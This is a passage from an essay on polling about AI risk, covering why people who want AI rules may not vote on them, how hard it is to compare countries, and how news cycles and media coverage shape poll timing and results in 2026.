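But saying yes to a rule takes a few seconds and doesn't require the respondent to give anything up. Jain found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, which suggests that the demand for rules rarely determines how people vote. People may want rules but not prioritize them because they feel powerless and see little point in voting on an issue that they trust neither party to handle. It could equally be that they care more about something else.

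The published figures can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show whether the people who felt least in control took political action. A pollster could ask respondents how much influence they think citizens have over AI, whether they want stricter rules, and whether concern about AI has led them to contact a politician, attend a meeting or choose a candidate in the past year. If people who felt powerless wanted rules as much as others but acted less, low perceived efficacy would be the likely obstacle. If they acted just as often, campaigners would have to look for another obstacle.

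### Other countries

Most of these polls are American, and the United States is one of the more worried countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median across countries was about a third. People may be concerned about this increased use for many reasons unrelated to extinction.

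YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, so the rise was not only an American reaction to Trump. But its question was about AI's impact in general, so it doesn't show whether British fears of extinction divide along party lines, as American fears now do.

Extinction polls are harder to compare between countries than polls of general attitudes. Translators have to find an equivalent of "somewhat concerned", and people in different countries differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. A ten-point gap between two countries may therefore reflect language or habits in answering surveys. A change within one country, measured with the same wording, is usually more trustworthy.

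### How public reactions shape the polls

Pollsters respond to the news. YouGov introduced its British survey by asking where the public stood after that week's warnings about AI, and Quinnipiac's release began with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Between 13 and 28 September 2026, pollsters conducted at least five national polls of Americans about AI, for Politico, CBS, Reuters, the *Economist* and the Associated Press. Few readers of the results would have known how many such polls were conducted in a quiet month like April.

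This timing can mislead people about the trend. Suppose concern is normally 45%, jumps to 60% for a month after each alarming event and then falls back. A pollster who asks only after such events will find 60% every time and conclude that the public is permanently alarmed. One who asks in a calm month and again after a scandal will report a 15-point rise, although concern is about to return to its old level. Regular surveys avoid both errors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, for instance, put its main AI questions to a random-sample panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second wave ended before the September warnings, so it is a useful baseline for a third.

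The public can also change the questions directly. YouGov redesigned its 2023 survey after criticism in the press and on social media, and a Twitter user was among those who suggested listing AI beside other causes of extinction. The criticism improved the measurement. Campaigners shape polls too, by paying for them and choosing which dangers the questions mention.

Poll results then feed back into the news and politics. Politico published its poll on 16 September, and within a day outlets in Pakistan, Russia and the United States reported it. Politico saw signs of an "emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics" in the results. Common Dreams reported the poll alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's calls for mandatory safeguards and an event the day before where Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke against the AI industry.

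Such coverage could make further concern easier to express. In the smoke experiment by Latané and Darley, people who sat with calm companions were far less likely to report the smoke. A headline saying that 63% of Americans see a risk of destruction might have the opposite effect on someone who had assumed that only cranks worried about AI. It might also make a sceptic more suspicious that the concern is a fashionable panic. None of these polls tested either possibility, but an experiment could do so cheaply by showing the Politico result to half of its participants before asking all of them about AI.
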